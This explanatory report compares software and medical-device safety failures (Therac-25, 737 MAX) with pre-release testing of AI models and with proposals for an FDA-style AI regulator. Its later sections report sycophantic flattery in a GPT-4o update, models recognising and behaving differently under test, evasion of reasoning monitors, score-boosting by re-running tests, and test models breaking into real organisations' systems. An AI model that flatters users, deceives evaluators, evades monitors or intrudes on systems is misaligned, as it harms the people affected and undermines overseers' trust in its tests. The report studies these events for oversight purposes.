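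On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and finished within eight seconds. Meanwhile, the software had begun to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for edits during that time, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first step. Another part of the program registered the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam stayed at X-ray strength and reached the patient with nothing in its path.

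The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The dose it displayed was far too low, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and it fired again. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report later estimates of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same fault gave another patient in Tyler a fatal overdose.

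The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter read zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through a set-up routine but could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press a button when the counter was at zero, so the program did not check the turntable.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to find either fault, because one depended on a fast typist and the other on exact timing. AECL's quality assurance manager told customers that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that this meant hours of use.

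A single programmer had developed the Therac-25's software over several years from an earlier model's code, with routines borrowed from the Therac-20, which turned out to share the fault behind the Tyler accidents. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class started, because beginners edited their entries in unusual ways. After the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist traced the blown fuses to the same bug. The Therac-20's circuits had cut off the beam each time, so nobody was hurt and nobody had looked for a bug. The machine's years of safe use were therefore not evidence that its software was safe.

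### AECL's assurances

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch system and told customers that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In January 1986, the Yakima clinic reported burns on an earlier patient. AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused them and that there were apparently no similar cases. The clinic's physicist later wrote that the 100,000-fold claim was one reason the staff had believed AECL's reply.

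The company gave Tyler the same assurance after the first accident there, although a patient in Georgia had already sued it over an overdose. Fritz Hager, the Tyler clinic's physicist, found the fault after the second accident. He and the operator practised until they could type the correction fast enough to make "Malfunction 54" appear. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained how fast to type.

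The FDA had never approved the Therac-25. It had required only that AECL file a premarket notification showing that the machine was "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. The Therac-25 did the same job as older machines but lacked many of the parts that had kept them safe. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification.

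The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, but let clinics keep using it with temporary precautions while AECL worked on repairs. In February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose, it had AECL tell clinics to stop routine treatment, and Canada did the same. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The FDA therefore insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable, so that another software error would not be enough to injure someone. It accepted AECL's repair plan only after several revisions.

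In 1990 Congress passed a law requiring hospitals to report serious incidents with medical devices. Until then only manufacturers and importers had to, and congressional auditors had found that the FDA heard of fewer than 1 percent of device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in hospitals. The law also let the agency regulate how companies design devices. According to the FDA, poor design, including software problems, had caused 45 to 50 percent of device recalls between 1985 and 1989.

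Since June 1997 manufacturers have had to validate the software in their devices, and to validate it again when they change it. Validation means producing documented evidence that the software meets users' needs. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports that software caused 242 of the 3,140 device recalls the agency analysed from 1992 to 1998, and that in 79 percent of those 242, the company had introduced the defect in a change made after the product first went on sale. A review of only the original version would have missed most of these defects.

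### An airliner that followed the rules

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017 as an update of a model from 1967.

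On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta led the plane's MCAS software to push the nose down more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control. On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor also led MCAS to push down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff.

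The Lion Air aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before. An extra pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain did not record this fix in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, with no coding error like those in the Therac-25, but the design relied on a single sensor and on pilots reacting within a few seconds. Leveson and Turner had written in 1993 that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes like this in what the software is supposed to do. Checking a program against its specification cannot catch such mistakes.

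The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts on its behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. These employees know the aircraft well, but they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers. House investigators found cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the agency. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the arrangement did not make these employees independent enough.

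The FAA also lacked important information. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail further. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the extension when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these officials. A jury later acquitted one pilot of fraud, and prosecutors did not charge the other. Boeing also failed to tell the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic.

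Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each aircraft if regulators required such training.

The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. House investigators took two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules as proof that the rules needed fixing.

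The FAA's reaction to the Lion Air crash was also weak. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries already had. It allowed the aircraft back into service in November 2020 with a version of MCAS that compares readings from both sensors.

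### What Congress changed

Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must itself approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and appoint advisers to work with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, adds that the Act makes it illegal to put undue pressure on these employees. It also repeals two 2018 provisions that told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by delegating as much as it could.

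Delegation itself remained in place, as FLYING (2021) noted. Without it, the FAA would need to hire many more engineers with the same specialised knowledge. A manufacturer can also influence the agency's own testing. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the recertification that followed the crashes, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure.

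An AI regulator without such specialists would also be tempted to delegate. Licensed private auditors, proposed in some plans for AI regulation, would have similarly divided loyalties if developers chose and paid them.

### Three ways to sell an AI device

The FDA reviews medical devices that contain AI through the same three routes as other devices.

| Route | Type of device | What the company must show |
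|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one |
| De Novo | A new type with low or moderate risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective, given rules that the FDA sets for its type |
| Premarket approval | The highest risk, such as an artificial heart valve | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective |

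The Therac-25 reached the market by the first route, though the FDA now expects much more evidence about software. The route is still called "premarket notification", but the company cannot sell its device until the agency agrees that it is equivalent to one already on the market.

By July 2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had about 1,250 entries, and it has grown since. Most of the devices analyse medical images, and the great majority came through the 510(k) route. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Windecker and colleagues examined 903 of these devices and found that clinical studies had been reported for 505. Only 12 of those studies were randomised.

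Many of these devices do not need a trial like ILLUMINATE to show that they are accurate. The maker of a program that detects bleeding in brain scans, for example, can test it on old scans for which doctors already know the answer. In 2018 the FDA used its De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, a program that detects eye damage caused by diabetes. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified 87 percent of those with more than mild damage and about 90 percent of those without.

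But accuracy is a surrogate endpoint. Patients benefit only if doctors act on a correct result and the treatment helps, and they may be worse off if doctors trust a wrong one. Randomised trials can measure these effects. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. With AI support, radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent fewer scans to read.

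### Approving updates in advance

A common objection to requiring approval for AI is that software changes too often. A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If it has to wait months each time, it may put off improvements.

The FDA handles this with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will build and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can later release changes that follow it without applying again. The maker of the brain scan program might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. It would commit to releasing a new version only if, on scans not used in its training, that version found at least as many bleeds as the old one and raised no more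 false alarms. A change outside the plan, such as using the program to look for tumours, would need a new review.

The first of these plans appeared in 2020, two years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them, according to the law firm Covington's note *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans directly address the danger seen in the recall figures, because the FDA reviews the method for testing changes as well as the first version.

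A similar plan could have covered CrowdStrike's content files. A regulator could have approved the testing procedure once, including a trial run on a real computer, and let the company release each new file as soon as it passed. But the company runs the tests and judges the results itself, so the regulator still depends on the company's honesty. The company must also know in advance what kinds of change it will make, which is realistic for a program that reads brain scans but much less so for a general-purpose model whose next version may have abilities its developer did not predict.

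### A board exam for generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to test than a program that labels scans. A user can ask it almost anything, and it may answer the same question differently each time. In a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA acknowledges that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for the usual testing to be practical.

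The FDA published a discussion paper on the problem on August 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19. The agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change in policy. Lawyers at Covington think formal guidance could be months or years away.

One idea in the paper is to test these devices somewhat as medical boards test doctors. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes an exam that would cover clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and how well the device works for different patients and settings. For example, a device would have to recognise an emergency and pass it to a human. It would then be tested on real cases. A low-risk device might be tested only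 on old records, while a riskier one might run alongside doctors in a clinic without affecting treatment. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer might have to watch for declining performance and repeat the exam.

The FDA suggests that the pass mark could be the performance of a median clinician, or of a panel of qualified ones. This is a more practical standard than perfection, since the doctors patients would otherwise see also make mistakes. But the right comparison depends on who would use the device, because someone with no access to a doctor could benefit from a device that performs worse than the median clinician.

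An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, but that did not make it fit to treat patients. A human candidate's score is informative partly because the candidate also has years of supervised training. A model may answer hard exam questions correctly and then miss something that no medical student would miss. The test on real cases is therefore more important than the exam.

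Most makers of these devices will build on a general-purpose model from another company, which may change it at any time. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. The agency suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential file about their model for device makers to cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

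The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says the agency's device centre has in practice been reluctant to do this. The rofecoxib case suggests that such monitoring would need a comparison group of similar people treated without the device.

Others want new rules for medical AI. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. These hospitals can follow what happens to their patients, which a manufacturer often cannot, but they also have an interest in finding that their own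 models work. In September 2025, Britain's medicines and devices regulator set up a national commission, which is due to recommend a framework for AI in healthcare in 2026. The commission's call for evidence covered how to keep patients safe as AI tools change, and how companies, hospitals and clinicians should share responsibility.

### The same answer without a review

A general chatbot without FDA clearance can answer the same medical question as a cleared device. Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body in certain ways. The FDA judges that intention mainly from the company's labels and advertising, although it can consider other evidence. For example, a flat wooden stick is a medical device if a company sells it as a tongue depressor, but not if the company sells it as an ice cream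 stick.

A company that advertises a chatbot for diagnosing skin cancer therefore needs the FDA's permission. A company that sells a general assistant usually does not, even if millions of people send it pictures of their moles. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, and said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI said then that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI products count as devices.

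The FDA has good reason to rely on intended use, because otherwise it might have to review search engines and encyclopaedias. Intended use also gives reviewers a definite claim to test. But relying on it rewards companies for claiming less. A small company that tests its program on one disease and advertises the results must go through review, while a much larger company can avoid review by making no medical claims, even if more people rely on its product for the same purpose.

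## GPT-4o and Claude Mythos Preview: how AI companies test models before release

In 2025 and early 2026, American AI developers chose the tests for a new chatbot, ran most of them and decided whether the results were good enough. They call this pre-deployment evaluation. In April 2025, it failed to stop OpenAI from releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. A year later, it led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep a new model from the public because the model was so good at breaking into computers.

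### The update that users liked

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, in April, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. To update the model, OpenAI had it write answers, scored them, and adjusted it so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score helped to weaken the main one, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy.

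OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, and answers about subjects such as suicide | Nothing that blocked the release |
| Hands-on use by staff experts | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
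| A/B test on a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these pre-release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The company therefore had to weigh good scores against a few testers' unease. It released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

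The A/B test measured only whether users liked the answers. Users' approval is a surrogate endpoint for whether a chatbot helps them, and it is a poor one for detecting flattery because flattery pleases people. OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating, much as if Pfizer had judged torcetrapib by HDL alone. A larger A/B test would have made the company more confident in its conclusion without correcting the error.

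Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks combining them may have caused the problem. That is a reason to test the finished product as well as its parts.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, while rofecoxib stayed on sale for more than five years. But users could see the flattery immediately. Two days of monitoring would probably not reveal that a chatbot was slowly making some people dependent on it.

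OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates in future. The changes were sensible, but OpenAI would still judge for itself whether it had kept its promises.

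### A model for selected partners

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking it for dangerous behaviour before letting staff use it widely from February 24, 2026, the first time the company had run such a check before wide internal use. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, all without human help. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give access only to selected partners, for defensive work. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that no developer had initially withheld a model from all public use since OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

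Anthropic explained the decision in the model's system card, a document that developers publish to describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. Its voluntary safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company judged the risk of catastrophe to be low but acknowledged that some of the evidence was weak. The model did so well on many of the objectively scored tests that they could no longer measure its limits, so Anthropic relied more on trends and staff impressions. Late in the process, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. A drug reviewer could ask for another trial after such an admission.

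The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran its own evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

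The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test could not show whether it would succeed in attacking a well-protected company. But the result may also understate what the model could do, because its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computation. Phase 1 drug researchers increase the dose to learn how much people can tolerate, whereas these testers stopped before finding the model's limit.

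By May the institute was testing a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that the institute had estimated in February that cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that the latest models had substantially exceeded that rate. Even at the February rate, cyber abilities would grow nearly sixfold during a typical twelve-month drug review.

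### Was it like a trial phase?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike among the first partners with access to Claude Mythos Preview. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By May 22, about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an Anthropic update, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

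Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 apparent flaws that the model had rated serious. They found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. But the software's maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic blamed this partly on a shortage of people to write patches and partly on how recently it had sent the reports.

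In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. Anthropic's reason is that attackers could use those details before maintainers fix the flaws. Drug companies rarely have this reason to withhold results, because publishing a trial does not make the drug more dangerous.

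Anthropic then widened access in steps, as in a series of drug trials. It added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. It later developed the Fable models for the public, with safeguards that block or limit their answers in risky areas. By November it offered one underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2 and to vetted security and biology researchers as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In the meantime, the US government had put export controls on an earlier version, Mythos 5, and then lifted them.

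But the early partners were using the model to repair software, and Anthropic did not set up a comparison group or decide in advance what result would justify wider release. A patient in a drug trial bears the drug's risks, so researchers can learn about those risks by following the patient. The main risk from Mythos Preview was to people whose computers a criminal might attack with it. Observing banks and software companies as they protected their own systems could reveal little about that risk. Anthropic would make the model generally available only after developing much stronger safeguards, and it would judge for itself whether they were strong enough.

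Restricted access gave defenders a head start, as intended. In that respect, it resembled limiting a dangerous medicine to specialists more than testing one.

### How an evaluation differs from a trial

| Question | Phase 3 drug trial | AI evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs it? | The drug company, under FDA rules and with an ethics committee's approval | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
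| What is the comparison? | Similar patients, chosen by chance, who do not get the drug | Usually an earlier model |
| Is the main outcome fixed in advance? | Yes, in a written plan | Sometimes, but the developer can change or repeat tests |
| Who judges the result? | The FDA, which reanalyses the data | The developer |
| Must the company publish? | Yes, US law requires a summary of the results | The developer decides most of what to include |
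| Who can stop it? | The company, the ethics committee or the FDA | Usually only the developer |

System cards can cover many topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself, and safeguards. But the developer decides how much to explain. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Fortune magazine that OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about a test of how often the model makes things up, and didn't even include the number of questions. Fortune's article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), says that OpenAI had raised some of the model's scores around the launch. Some experts suspected that OpenAI had re-run tests under different conditions to get better scores, which the article describes as a known practice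 across the industry.

Repeating a test and publishing the best result can raise a model's score even if the model does not improve. Suppose chance makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. A company that publishes the best of five runs gains about 2.3 points on average. A drug company could do this with five phase 3 trials only by hiding the other four from the FDA. An AI company may have a good reason to re-run a test, such as a fault in the first attempt, but readers need to know how many attempts there were.

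Outside testers sometimes change what a company releases. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. It tested a version without the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology and found that it rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

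SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access to the model, and OpenAI released the model four days later. This is much faster than a drug review, though it was enough time to find and fix a specific weakness. SecureBio could only advise OpenAI on whether to release the model.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

To measure how much more harm a person could do with a chatbot than with a search engine, researchers have to give some people a chatbot and withhold it from others. Comparing a new model with an old one shows which is more capable, but not this difference in harm.

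In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no teacher, and the chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

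The trial had most of the features that made ILLUMINATE believable. An ethics committee approved it, and the researchers registered its main outcome before it began. The graders did not know which participants had used a chatbot, although the participants themselves knew. The researchers loosened one threshold for success after the sessions ended, but before they knew which group anyone was in.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which four people in the chatbot group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did. Chatbot users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but chance could plausibly explain that gap. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even if they did not finish.

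The result is only mildly reassuring about those chatbots. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the chatbot group to succeed. So few participants succeeded that the 95 percent confidence interval for the chatbot group's success rate is wide, running from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

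Chatbots had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, so the trial also showed that a model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to what people can do with its help. Part of the difficulty was the hands-on laboratory work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Chatbots also often made mistakes when choosing genetic sequences and materials, and novices could not easily spot them.

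The study ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it the following February, after developers had released more capable models. The researchers warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models can do. This delay is a problem for any rule modelled on drug trials, because a drug does not change during its trial. A regulator could require a new trial only when a model seems much more capable than earlier ones, but it would need cheaper tests to identify such models.

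The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, provided part of the money. It had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the design. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, and have more control over them.

### Three million conversations

A model test can be much larger than a drug trial, because a computer can run millions of conversations without putting patients at risk. But a popular model also has far more users than any drug.

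By the rule of three, a developer needs three million test conversations with no cases of a given harm to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the harm occurs in fewer than 1 in a million conversations. A service that handles a billion conversations a day handles three million in about four minutes, and a harm that occurs in 1 in a million conversations would still occur about 1,000 times a day.

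The developer also has to recognise the harm when it happens. OpenAI could have run three million conversations with the April update and counted no failures, because it had no test for sycophancy. And the calculation assumes that test conversations resemble real ones, but criminals deliberately look for the rare wording that gets past a safeguard, and they can reuse it once they find it.

OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in September 2026, six days after it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the card's change log, the company added a note that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

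### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a drug, an AI model can recognise signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It can make test results a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading the programs that monitor its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the new model scored about the same as the old one on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. He argues that if tests are becoming more misleading, equal scores mean developers are losing ground.

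Anthropic similarly reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Such counts are hard to interpret. Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more of these remarks than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings. The counts also miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

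Even so, this could greatly change the earlier calculation. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 300,000 of the three million conversations provide any evidence. The developer can then rule out only rates above 1 in 100,000, so a billion conversations a day could still include up to 10,000 cases.

### When the test does the harm

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found that three models had broken into three real organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI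 models and is now investigating. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

In the tests, the models were asked to break into fictional targets and told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. They were also running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds before release, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Such a test can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use.

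Evaluation awareness also contributed to the incident, because some of the models mistook the real internet for a test. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic could not tell how they would behave in a real system.

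Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that its models might behave this badly. The company has since added tests based on the incidents. It now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions as low, up from very low.

Since the thalidomide disaster, American law has strictly regulated drug trials as well as sales, and participants must consent. No agency or ethics committee had to approve the cyber tests, and the organisations whose systems the models entered had not consented. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that test its models without safeguards.

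An AI approval rule that applied only to releases would not cover such tests or a developer's own use of a model. Anthropic's staff had used versions of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic said in its risk report that they used it heavily.

If a government agency tested the models itself, it would need safety rules too. On August 4, the UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

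## Proposals for an FDA-style regulator of AI, 2016 to 2024, and whether the drug model fits

The idea of an FDA for AI is older than ChatGPT. In March 2016 the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency for algorithms in *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016). The agency could block especially complex and risky products, such as the software in self-driving cars, until trials had proved them safe and effective. His law review article with the same title (Tutt, 2017) argues that criminal law and lawsuits could not adequately address the harms from algorithms. In 2019 Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell made a similar case in the *Wired* article *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, which compares ordinary software testing to checking a drug for contaminants without studying what its active ingredients do.

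In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could withdraw the licence, and each model would have to pass set tests before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape. Altman also wanted independent audits, according to the testimony reprinted in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) reports that at the same hearing Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and a critic of the AI industry, asked for an FDA-like system to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Unlike Altman's licence, which would cover development, Marcus's review would cover release.

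That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework proposing an independent oversight body to license and audit developers (AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023), but Congress never enacted the framework.

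In 2023, Markus Anderljung and other researchers suggested that a company should need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe Before Sale* by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. They argued for FDA-style approval of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, with oversight from before the design stage until after release.

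In a 2024 study, the AI Now Institute concluded that the FDA's methods suit finished applications best, because a regulator can test an application for its intended use. For the models those applications are built on, the institute suggested borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and at a minimum requiring developers to document their models and training data. It took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

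### Testing plus a veto

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drugs more closely than most. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether to allow all or part of that step.

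An approval system needs both required tests and a regulator that can block release. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report test results but did not make release depend on them. A drug company follows the FDA's rules for trials because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. It also runs more trials than it would choose to, because the FDA usually wants stronger evidence than the company does. According to Carpenter and Ezell, those trials are the main cost of approval, rather than the agency's decision.

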